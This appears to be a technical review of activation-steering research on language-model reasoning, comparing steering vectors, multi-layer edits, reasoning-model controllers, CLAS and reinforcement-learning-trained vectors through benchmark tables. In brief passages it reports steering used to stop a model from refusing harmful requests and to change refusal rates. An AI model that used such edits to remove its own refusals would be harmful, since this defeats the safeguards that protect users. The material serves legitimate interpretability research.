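h → h + α‖h‖d

where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. With α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the state itself.

The researchers used 256 other problems to choose the layer and strength. For each problem, they took one attempt from the second group, kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it, and had the model finish it twice, with at most 12,288 new tokens each. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 26.6% of the unedited continuations ended in the right answer, compared with 66.0% when the vector was added at layer 18 with α = 0.3. This was the best of 78 combinations of layer and strength tested on the same problems, so the 66.0% is probably a little too high. But luck in choosing the best combination can't explain a gain of 39 points, because each score is based on 512 continuations.

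Next, the models wrote entire solutions with the vector added at every generated token. The test used 120 competition problems, with 12 samples each and the layer and strength already fixed. The fourth column of the table gives the results, and the last column gives the accuracy of a student model that learned from the steered model and then worked without any edit:

| Model | α | Unedited | Steered throughout | Student |
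|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6% | 25.6% (−42.0) | 71.9% (+4.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4% | 13.8% (−26.6) | 44.0% (+3.6) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1% | 62.2% (−1.9) | 66.3% (+2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3% | 62.1% (−1.2) | 68.0% (+4.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3% | 62.4% (+0.1) | 65.3% (+3.0) |

For the first model, the setting that rescued the most half-finished attempts cut accuracy on new problems by more than half. The model generates text freely in both tests, so the contrast isn't simply between forced and free text. In the rescue test, the steered model wrote up to 12,288 tokens of its own and still did well.

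The rescue test also gave the model a beginning that it had written without steering. It used different problems, a higher sampling temperature and a much tighter length limit than the competition test, which allowed 38,912 tokens. The limit may matter a lot because the vector comes partly from a contrast between quick and slow solutions. The vector could rescue an attempt just by getting the model to finish in time, but on a new problem with plenty of room, it could end the reasoning before the model has done the necessary work.

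Another experiment also suggests that the vector partly encodes length. The researchers built a vector from correct attempts alone, subtracting the long ones from the short ones, and a student trained with it improved. When they instead used correct and incorrect attempts of matching length, the student improved at first but then fell below the unedited model.

### How a student can gain from a poor writer

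The student starts as a copy of the original model and writes an answer without steering. A frozen copy with the steering vector, the teacher, reads this answer as forced text and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then changes the student's weights, through LoRA, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. At each position the loss is

Σ min(T(v) · log(T(v)/S(v)), 0.06)

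where T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Without the cap of 0.06, this would be the KL divergence. The cap keeps a few tokens from dominating the training.

Because the text is forced, the steered teacher's mistakes at one position don't carry over to the next. The student also learns only part of the teacher's shift, because the loss is capped and training stops after 200 updates. Either could explain why the student improves while the steered model gets worse, and the two explanations can't be separated in this experiment.

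The vector's content matters. The student's accuracy declined during training when the teacher used a random, shuffled or reversed vector. Five other combinations of layer and strength gave student scores of 68.7% to 69.9%, compared with 71.9% for the chosen combination and 67.6% for the original model.

The 71.9% may slightly overstate the student's performance. The researchers saved the student every 25 updates, and they label this score in a plot as the best average on the four competitions, which suggests that they used the test problems to choose among the saved versions. Still, all five students improved. In Vitenko's experiment, a student trained on text from a steered model lost a little accuracy, though the aim there was to shorten the traces.

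### Does the probe read a mere correlate?

Kirin's study offers a good case that information can be readable without steering the output. Facts about the question, simple features of the wording and the timing of the answer accounted for much of what the probe could predict, and changing these would not obviously improve the reasoning.

In Liu's study, the signal for overthinking may appear too late to guide steering. At the last prompt token, before any reasoning, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 54.4%. The matching figure at the end of the trace is 62.3%, about 8 points higher. Liu uses 71.6% instead, which makes the gap 17 points. A good part of the signal still appears only as the model writes, and steering can't correct a trace that is already finished. The probe's confidence on a question was also uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (correlation −0.002).

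Nwadike and colleagues' task shows why even a perfect reading of the hidden state may not help. Once the model has used up numbers it needs to reach the target, it can't succeed without going back, whatever the hidden state contains. A useful edit would have to change the next step the model writes, and the right step is different for every set of numbers. The right option also varies between medical questions, even when the model can produce it. In Liu's test, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

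Refusing a request is a more uniform behavior, and the same software did affect it. In a control with 50 borderline requests, Liu's strongest vector against compliance raised refusals from 4 to 9. This suggests that the problem lies in the target rather than in broken code, though the control is small and much easier than medical reasoning. Ward and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which a vector made a model backtrack more but the same direction detected backtracking poorly.

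### Are the edits too weak or too strong?

Kirin's edits may well have been too weak. Liu's edits were strong enough to change a large share of the answers, but none of the strengths tested, from 0.5 to 3, produced a reliable gain.

In Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation, the two models steered at strength α = 0.3 lost 42.0 and 26.6 points, while the three steered at 0.1 or less lost at most 1.9. But both strongly steered models are DeepSeek models, and each model was tested at only one strength, so the data can't separate the effect of strength from that of model type. Weak steering also gained nothing, so a lower strength might have prevented the damage to the DeepSeek models without improving them.

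The number of edited tokens matters as well as the size of each edit. Vitenko's vector had the same norm as the hidden state, over three times the relative strength that ruined the DeepSeek models. But Vitenko added it only at paragraph breaks, and scores fell by about 1 to 3 points.

### Do errors build up?

If errors grow as the model continues from its own altered text, that would explain why the steered teacher is useful on the student's text but poor at writing its own. It would also explain why Kirin's adapter worked on forced text but not in free generation, and perhaps why Nwadike and colleagues' optimised vector failed.

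The rescue test complicates this account, because steering worked there over thousands of tokens. Perhaps the beginning of a trace is especially sensitive. In a small test by Liu, apparently on 100 questions, steering only the first half of the trace lowered accuracy by 11 points, while steering only the second half or the whole trace lowered it by 7. If damage grew with the number of edited tokens, steering the whole trace should have lowered accuracy the most. Cheng and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by waiting 5,000 tokens before steering, which fits the same pattern. A direct test would apply the same vector at several strengths, starting at different points in traces for the same problems.

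### Is the information stored in too many places?

An edit at one site may leave other copies of the same information intact. This could be why Okcu and colleagues' single direction did no better than a random one. In Kirin's looped model, a probe trained on the fourth pass through the layers to rank finished answers also worked fairly well on the first pass, so similar information is available at many sites.

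Redundancy alone predicts that an edit will have little effect, because the untouched copies of the information preserve the output. This could explain why the single edits in Nwadike and colleagues' study changed few answers. It fits Liu's results poorly, since those edits changed many answers and often did harm. Spreading the edit over three or five layers in Liu's study, or over all 22 heads in Nwadike and colleagues', didn't help either. These tests cover only fixed directions derived from the same kinds of contrasts, so an edit that coordinates its changes across sites could still do better.

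### Are the samples too small?

In Liu's study, the interval for the vector aimed at each type of failure ends at +2.4 points, so the data are compatible with a small gain but not a large one. Liu also argues that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if the edits worked. But that calculation wrongly treats the results as independent, even though they reuse the same questions and related vectors.

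Nwadike and colleagues' best result was 5 answers corrected and 3 made wrong. The interval runs from about −1.4 to +2.9 points, and is fairly narrow because so few answers changed. In Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation, which used 120 problems with 12 samples each, chance can't explain the losses of 42.0 and 26.6 points, but the changes of −1.9, −1.2 and +0.1 points could be noise.

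## Edits spread over several layers, heads or moments

Spreading fixed directions over several layers or heads didn't help in Liu's medical tests or in Nwadike and colleagues' arithmetic task. An edit may do better when its parts work together or vary with the text.

Some methods spread an edit over several places in the network, some vary it over time, and some do both. For example, an experimenter can add a different fixed vector at each of 12 layers at every token, which spreads the edit only over places. To vary an edit only over time, the experimenter can edit a single layer and use a controller to set which tokens are edited and how strongly.

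### How a lower edit changes the state that a higher edit meets

A layer reads the hidden state h and adds its own result, F(h). If an experimenter adds v₁ before the layer and v₂ after it, the state becomes

h + v₁ + F(h + v₁) + v₂

When v₁ is added at one layer and v₂ at a later one, the first edit changes the state at the second site in two ways. The residual stream carries v₁ forward, and the layers in between produce different outputs because their input has changed. If v₂ was computed from unedited runs, it was computed for a different state from the one it is added to.

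Suppose the hidden state is a single number h and the layer adds 2(h − 1)² to it. In failed runs the state is 1 before the layer and still 1 after it. In successful runs it is 2 before the layer and 4 after it. The difference of means is therefore 1 at the site before the layer and 3 at the site after it.

| Edit to a failed run | State before the layer | Layer adds | Final state (target 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
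| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 1 below | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Add 3 above | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Two steering vectors that each produce the intended change alone overshoot it when applied together. Halving both strengths produces too small a change, because the layer isn't linear. The strengths must be matched to each other, usually by training or tuning them together.

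Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, measured how neuron edits interact in Llama 3.2 3B on an English-to-French translation task. They took the 16 neurons that a gradient estimate ranked as most helpful and edited some of them singly and in pairs from different layers. Editing a few of these neurons lowered the score of the correct word, contrary to the estimate. The pairs gave the best result when the two neurons were edited with different strengths.

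### Twelve layers against one

*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of editing one layer with editing many. Qwen3.5-9B acts as a tutor, and each edit is meant to make its next reply use a particular one of seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint, asking the student to justify a step or stating the answer. Another language model classifies the replies, and the hit rate is the share classified as the intended move.

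The standard edit adds a vector at every other layer from 6 to 28, which makes 12 layers. Training adjusts all 12 vectors together. The steered model writes replies, and the judge sorts them into those that make the intended move (y⁺) and those that make another (y⁻). The optimiser then raises

Δ = log(P(y⁺)/P(y⁻)) with the edit − log(P(y⁺)/P(y⁻)) without it

The model writes new replies with the improved vectors, and the cycle runs five times. At strength 1.5, the hit rate was 88% to 89% on new conversations from the two training datasets and 81% on a third dataset not used in training.

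Fawzi and colleagues compared the 12-layer edit with an edit at layer 20 alone. At the same multiplier, 12 vectors would add up to a much larger edit than one, so they lengthened the layer-20 vector to match the combined length of the 12 edits at strength 1.5. The 12-layer edit still had a higher hit rate on all seven moves, each with p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests.

This matching removes one unfair advantage but may create another, because the edit at layer 20 is several times larger than the edit at any single layer in the other condition. If each of the 12 edits has length 1, the layer 20 edit has length 12 when the total is the sum of the lengths, or √12 (about 3.5) when the total is the length of all 12 vectors joined into one. The paper's wording fits both readings.

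A push that large could make the model's replies incoherent. Even with the 12-layer edit, relevance and fluency drop sharply above strength 2.0, which is only a third more than the strength used in the comparison. The paper reports hit rates for the layer-20 edit but not relevance or fluency, so a miss could be a well-written reply that makes the wrong move, or it could be gibberish. Telling them apart would require measuring both fluency and hit rate over a range of strengths at layer 20.

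Layer 20 may also have been a poor choice. Fawzi and colleagues took it from earlier work on Qwen models, but their own tests suggest that lower layers matter more. Removing the vectors at layers 6 to 12 reduced the hit rate for six of the seven moves, while removing those at layers 22 to 28 reduced it for none and raised it for one. Vectors trained only at layers 6 to 12 were competitive with the full set on four moves. The best single layer might therefore have done much better than layer 20, but the experiment didn't measure this directly.

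The 12-layer result depends on how the vectors are trained to work together as well as on how many there are. A competing training method used layers 6 to 28 and the same preference pairs and number of training steps, but it learned from a fixed collection of pairs instead of cycling through fresh replies. Its hit rates were lower on every move.

### When one layer is enough

Ernst and colleagues limited how many entries an edit may change, not the length of the edit. They edited the outputs of attention heads at the last prompt token. They called each entry of those outputs a neuron, a term that other studies use for MLP entries.

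The method averages each neuron's activation over prompts with ten worked examples and over prompts with none. The difference between the two averages shows how the neuron changes when the prompt includes examples of the task. The method multiplies this difference by a gradient to predict how much the change would help, and picks the neurons with the largest predictions. It then repeatedly revises the selection and the strength of each neuron's edit with the current edit in place, which lets it account for interactions between layers.

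The tests covered 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of words, and scored only the first token of the answer. Six of the tasks have answers that don't appear in the prompt. On these six, Qwen 3 8B gave the following average accuracies:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Function vector at its best layer | 33% |
| 64 neurons, selected once with one shared strength | 53% |
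| 64 neurons, selection and strengths revised | 87% |
| As many neurons as the residual stream has entries, revised | 89% |

Ernst and colleagues then confined the edit to one layer, a third of the way up the network. One layer was enough for an effective edit with 64 or more neurons, but with fewer, spreading them over all layers was clearly better. A likely reason is that the few most useful neurons sit in different layers, while with more neurons the optimiser can produce the same effect using weaker ones in a single layer.

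The advantage of spreading may be smaller than it looks, because the single layer was fixed in advance. When the method was not restricted to one layer, most of its 64 neurons were in the middle and later layers, so a later single layer might have worked with fewer neurons. The two versions also edited the same number of neurons, but the total size of their edits differed. The result is therefore compatible with the one from PIVOT, where the total length was equal and the number of edited entries differed by a factor of 12.

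The two studies also differ on where to edit. In a further test with AxBench's writing concepts, the method placed almost no neurons in the first third of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, whereas the tutoring edits relied most on early layers. One study edited head outputs and the other the residual stream, so there may be no general rule about the best depth.

Neither comparison involves long mathematical reasoning. One scores mainly single tokens and the other short tutoring replies.

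### Choosing which heads to edit

Generative causal mediation chooses which attention heads to edit by estimating how much each one contributes to the difference between two contrasting long responses, rather than by how well a probe can detect the behaviour from its activations.

A small exploratory experiment compared editing 17 attention heads with removing a single direction, on a safety task rather than a reasoning one. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. For each question, the experimenter ran the original model and copied its activations into the 17 heads of the fine-tuned model. On 36 held-out questions, a language-model judge rated 27 answers as safe after this edit, compared with 10 after removing the direction and 3 with no edit.

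The gap is large, but the two methods differ in more than the number of sites. The pasted activations came from a model that was working on the same question and gave 30 safe answers itself, whereas the direction was the same for every question. Adding three examples of safe answers to the prompt produced 23 safe answers without editing any hidden states.

### A reasoning model as the controller

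Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), some of whom built the backtracking vectors for the DeepSeek models, used a controller to test what a base model learns when it is trained into a reasoning model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* examines whether the model learns new ways of reasoning or learns when to use those it already has. The researchers built hybrids in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model decides when to steer it.

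They did this for nine pairs of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project and were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers. Four are DeepSeek models trained by distillation, meaning they learned to imitate traces generated by the much larger R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

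The first step finds categories of reasoning without a predefined list. The reasoning models generated traces for 12,102 exam questions, and the researchers averaged the hidden states within each sentence. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder to learn a short list of directions, usually 5 to 15, and approximate each average with at most three of them. They used another language model to name each direction based on the sentences that activated it most strongly, which gave names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations". When the researchers trained one autoencoder five times from different starting points, an average of 93% of the directions matched between runs, so the categories don't seem to be accidents of training.

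The second step trains the vectors. The reasoning model writes solutions to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and the base model reads them as forced text. At many tokens, the base model's top choice is the token that the reasoning model wrote. Training uses only the tokens where the two differ. The autoencoder reads the reasoning model's hidden state there and assigns it a category c. The edit to the base model is

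h → h + α_c(h)·v_c

Each category has its own vector v_c, and a small network computes the strength α_c(h) from the base model's hidden state. Training adjusts the vectors and this network together to make the reasoning model's token more probable. The method edits a single layer, about 37% of the way up the base model. Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair and chose among them using 788 separate questions.

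In the last step, the hybrid writes freely. Both models process the text so far. If their top choices for the next token agree, the hybrid writes that token. Otherwise, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the category, the software adds that category's vector to the base model, and the steered base model chooses the token. Both models then continue from the extended text.

In one test problem, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The 32-billion-parameter ORZ hybrid first got 1. It then wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the correct answer, 17. Without steering, the base model got the problem wrong. The hybrid used steering on about 12% of the tokens.

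### How much of the gap the hybrids recover

Venhoff and colleagues report the part of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For the 32-billion-parameter ORZ pair on MATH-500, this is (81.8 − 61.1)/(95.8 − 61.1), or about 60%. The other pairs did as follows on the same 500 problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Recovery |
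|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
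| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

These gains were measured in free generation on held-out problems, and several are far too large to be due to chance. Across MATH-500, GSM8K and a further 1,000 problems in the style of MATH-500, the four ORZ pairs recovered 76% of the gap on average. The two larger ORZ pairs recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only about half of it on the harder problems. The paper reports 11% for the distilled pairs, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500 alone. Including the third test lowers it to about 8%.

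Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities that its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vector training may have worked badly for the distilled models. The categories may also have contributed to the distilled models' results. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled pair, two categories accounted for 99% of the edits on MATH-500, so its controller had almost no choice of edits.

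The prompts also differed, which complicates the measurement. The base model and the hybrid received only the question in a question-and-answer format, while the reasoning models also received an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers kept the base prompt bare so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But a better prompt might close part of the gap, and the comparison doesn't include one.

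### How much credit belongs to the controller

To find out which parts of the hybrid matter, Venhoff and colleagues disabled them in the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ pairs:

| Change to the hybrid | Average recovery on GSM8K and MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% in both |
| Category chosen at random | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
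| Steering at random tokens | −8% in the smaller pair, 28% in the larger |

The vectors need the right direction, and the hybrid has to select a suitable one. But these tests don't separate what the base model can do by itself from the information it gets from the reasoning model.

The hybrid checks every token against the reasoning model. Where the two models agree, which is about 88% of the text for the 32-billion-parameter ORZ pair, the hybrid writes exactly what the reasoning model would have written next. If it also copied the reasoning model's token at the remaining positions, its output would match the reasoning model's and it would recover the whole gap. The recovery score therefore measures how well a few vectors can replace the reasoning model at the tokens where the two models disagree.

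A disagreement between the two models is useful information even without a vector. In Mia's pen problem, suppose the base model's first choice is + and its second is ×. A disagreement shows that the reasoning model would not write +, and any edit that makes + less likely may then produce ×. A simple control would have the base model write its second choice at every disagreement, with no vector. If that recovered much of the gap, most of the improvement would be attributable to the reasoning model identifying the disagreements.

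The sparsity of the edits doesn't settle whether they carry enough information to produce correct answers. Venhoff and colleagues say that a handful of vectors on a small share of tokens carries too little, but some arithmetic casts doubt on this. In a 1,000-token trace with edits at 12% of tokens, the choice of positions can carry up to about 530 bits, and the choice among ten categories at each of the 120 edits can carry another 400. A numerical answer needs perhaps 10 or 20 bits. The total is only an upper limit, however, and a fixed vector for "performing calculations" can't specify which number to write.

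The experiment shows that a base model can write most of an ORZ model's solution with outside help at a minority of tokens, but not that it could do so with a guide that needs less compute. The hybrid makes little sense as a practical method, because it runs both models on every token and scored below the reasoning model in 26 of 27 test results. The exception was the smallest ORZ pair, which was ahead by less than a point on one test. A usable controller would have to work from the hidden states of the model it edits.

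### Letting the hidden state set the strength

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, built such a controller, called CLAS. After every layer, it applies the edit

h → h + (c·h + b)d

The direction d is fixed and comes from a probe. The weights c and the constant b come from training and turn the current hidden state into a strength. Suppose d = (0, 1), c = (0.5, 0) and b = −0.4. A token with state (2, 1) gets a strength of 0.6 and moves to (2, 1.6). A token with state (−1, 1) gets −0.9 and moves to (−1, 0.1), so the same vector pushes the two tokens in opposite directions. If every entry of c is zero, CLAS becomes ordinary steering with a fixed strength for each layer.

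CLAS can steer different parts of one text differently. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B filled in a structured record, and CLAS shifted the sentiment of two fields in opposite directions while leaving the format and a copied third field intact. A fixed steering strength would push both fields the same way.

Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with fixed-strength steering, LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks, including translation, writing C++ code and step-by-step arithmetic. The prompts didn't state the desired behaviour. For most tasks, they used 200 labelled prompts to find the direction d and ten prompts with sample completions to train the strengths on forced text. LoRA and ReFT learned from the same ten completions. All three trained methods used rank 1, so each could write along only one direction per layer. The models then wrote freely on 50 held-out prompts per task. The table gives the average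 score over ten tasks. It leaves out the eleventh, stopping the model from refusing harmful requests, which only the two steering methods managed.

| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

Each average comes from 500 prompts, so its margin of error is about 3.5 points near a score of 80, not counting variation between training runs. The difference between CLAS and LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama is within that margin, while both LoRA and ReFT score higher than CLAS on the smallest model. CLAS also had the labelled prompts, which the other two did not use. Labels are cheaper than written completions, so this advantage is reasonable in practice, but it favours CLAS when examples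 are scarce. The comparison gives little evidence about how the methods would perform with thousands of examples.

The benefit of CLAS over fixed strength varied by task. On GSM8K, the average over the four models rose from 42 to 76, while on positive sentiment, safety refusals and elaborate vocabulary the two methods were about equal. The goal in the GSM8K task is to bring out step-by-step reasoning that the prompt doesn't ask for, so the gain doesn't show that CLAS improves the reasoning of a model that is already reasoning.

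A trained strength can also make up for a meaningless direction. With random directions, fixed-strength steering averaged 32.0 on Qwen2.5-7B over all 11 tasks, and CLAS averaged 72.4. With the probe's directions, CLAS reached 86.5. On six tasks, GSM8K among them, random directions were competitive with the probe's. Much of the effect must then come from the pattern of strengths over layers and tokens, which later layers can learn to exploit even when the direction itself stands for nothing. (The model's weights stay frozen, so it is the training of c and b that finds a pattern those layers already respond to.)

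This seems to contradict the hybrids, where random vectors did harm. But Hsu and colleagues trained new strengths for each random direction, whereas Venhoff and colleagues kept the strengths fitted to the real vectors. Random directions are a much tougher control when the strengths are retrained for them.

Adjusting the strength isn't enough by itself. DSAS, an earlier method that uses a probe at each layer to detect when steering is appropriate, scored about the same as fixed-strength steering. Hsu and colleagues suggest this is because DSAS scales all its layers by one shared number, and because its probes learn to recognise a situation rather than which strength produces the desired text. The second reason is the same gap between reading and steering that appeared in the studies of success probes.

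### Editing once and choosing the problems

A controller can act once instead of at every token. During generation, the key-value cache stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token at each head: a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which supplies the information passed to them. Changing the entries for the last prompt token once, before generation starts, can influence every later token that attends to it. This edit can cover many layers and adds no work during generation, but its influence may weaken if later tokens stop attending to that position.

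Another option is to edit hidden states only on selected problems. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds slight noise to the input and measures how much the hidden states change. Long prompts tend to produce smaller changes, so it compares each problem with others of similar length. When a problem is hard and its hidden states change unusually little, the method applies a vector at several selected layers. The vector comes from the difference between hidden states with and without worked examples in the prompt.

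On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B improved from 82.4% to between 83.6% and 84.2% at three strengths, and Qwen3-4B from 82.0% to between 82.6% and 84.0%. The abstract gives best scores of 85.6% and 84.6%. With 500 problems and several strengths tried, gains of this size could be noise. Every strength in the table raised MATH-500 accuracy in all three Qwen3 models, which is some evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than it would be if the runs didn't share the same problems.

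An edit can help at one strength and do harm at another not much higher. The distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an accuracy of 85.4% without steering, 86.4% at strength 0.25 and 86.2% at 0.5. At 1.0 its accuracy fell to 32.0%, and its average output grew from 4,138 tokens to 7,519.

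## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Vectors computed from averages or probes rarely made a model more accurate in free generation. Reinforcement learning instead trains a vector on whether the edited model's own solutions are correct.

### The training loop

Training starts with a vector of zeros, which leaves the model unchanged, and repeats four steps:

1. The edited model writes several solutions to the same problem, sampling tokens at random.
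2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The software subtracts the problem's average reward from each reward. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. The optimiser changes the vector so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The model's weights stay frozen.

Step 4 follows the policy gradient:

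∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

J is the average reward, which training is meant to increase. π(y | x) is the probability that the edited model writes solution y to problem x, r(x, y) is that solution's reward, and b(x) is the average reward for the problem. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the vector's entries, and E is the average over problems and sampled solutions.

Suppose the model samples four solutions to Mia's problem. The program checks only answers inside a box, which the model produces with a formatting command. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the vector has only two numbers. Raising the first makes correct multiplication more likely, and raising the second makes a boxed answer more likely.

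| Solution | Reward | Advantage | ∇ log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, in a box | 1 | +0.75 | (1, 1) |
| 28, not in a box | 0 | −0.25 | (1, −1) |
| 76, in a box | 0 | −0.25 | (−1, 1) |
| 70, not in a box | 0 | −0.25 | (−1, −1) |

The optimiser multiplies each gradient by the advantage and averages the four products:

[0.75 × (1, 1) − 0.25 × (1, −1) − 0.25 × (−1, 1) − 0.25 × (−1, −1)] / 4 = (0.25, 0.25)

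With a step size of 0.1, the vector moves from (0, 0) to (0.025, 0.025). The update promotes the box as strongly as the multiplication because a solution must contain both to receive the reward.

If all four solutions had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the vector would not change. The model must therefore be able to solve some problems occasionally before training can begin.

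Kirin's adapter was trained with a similar algorithm and made no clear difference, but its edit was very weak and applied only to the last prompt token. The vectors below act on every token.

### One vector per layer against LoRA and full tuning

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for every layer of each of four models. They compared these vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full tuning, which trains all the weights. They used the same reward for all three methods, which required a correct answer in a box. Each score in the table is the average over eight solutions to each of 500 test problems. The training problems were different ones from the same dataset.

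| Model and dataset | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
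| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.63 untrained, 73.84 with the vectors and 78.91 with full tuning, so the vectors closed 94% of the gap. LoRA did better than the vectors in six of the eight rows. On MATH, the same Qwen model did worse with full tuning than with either LoRA or the vectors. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters guards against overfitting, but they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so the ones used for full tuning may have been poor.

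The rise from 0.6% to 73.8% probably overstates the improvement in mathematics by a good deal. A model that works out Mia's change correctly but ends with "She gets $28 back" scores zero under this reward because the answer isn't in a box. The comparison doesn't separate such cases from wrong arithmetic. One could do so by rescoring the untrained model's solutions with a program that accepts the answer in any form, or by showing the untrained model a few examples that end in a box.

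The results offer indirect evidence about how much of the gain comes from formatting. Vectors trained on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH to 48.7%, nearly as high as vectors trained on MATH itself. One would expect this if the vectors mostly taught the model to write out a solution and box the answer, since those habits help on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more informative because it already solved 66.0% of the GSM8K problems under the same scoring, so it could clearly use the format. The vectors still added 21 points, as many as full tuning did. Better formatting may explain some of that gain, but probably less than it could for a model that had not yet learned the format.

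### One layer against all layers

To find out how much one layer can do alone, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with all other layers unedited. They tested each vector on six mathematics benchmarks, both with random sampling and with greedy decoding. The table shows average scores for the Qwen model, whose 28 layers they number from 0:

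| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| Vector at layer 27 (last) | 29.4% | 38.7% |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Vector at layer 16 | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| Vector at layer 15 | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| Vector at layer 14 | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Full tuning | 43.8% | 46.0% |

Layers 12, 14, 15 and 17 each matched or beat the complete set of vectors under greedy decoding, but no single layer matched it under sampling.

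Sampling lowers the score of the untrained model by 10.5 points, of the model with a vector at layer 15 by 4.7 points, and of the fully tuned model by 2.2 points. It does not lower the score of the model with vectors at all layers. The single-layer vector evidently makes good tokens the most probable ones about as often as the vectors at all layers do, but it leaves more probability on bad tokens. Sinii and colleagues describe this as a failure to reduce the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities.

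A small difference in spread matters over a long trace. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the solution, a 500-token solution has a 61% chance of avoiding one. At 0.05% per token, that chance rises to 78%. Greedy decoding avoids most of these mistakes because it always picks the most probable token. The difference under sampling therefore looks like extra randomness rather than a missing ability that only a multi-layer edit could supply.

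The comparison has weak points. The best of the 28 layers will look slightly too good because it was picked by its scores on the same benchmarks used to report its performance. Three of the six benchmarks are also very small. AIME has 30 problems, so one extra solution moves the six-benchmark average by more than half a point, and differences of one or two points between layers mean little. For Llama, the best single layer reached 24.7% under sampling, compared with 25.8% for vectors at all layers and 26.4% for full tuning. The greedy comparison is unusable for Llama. The paper reports identical scores and margins of error for the all-layer vectors under sampling and greedy decoding, so one of the rows is probably a copying mistake.

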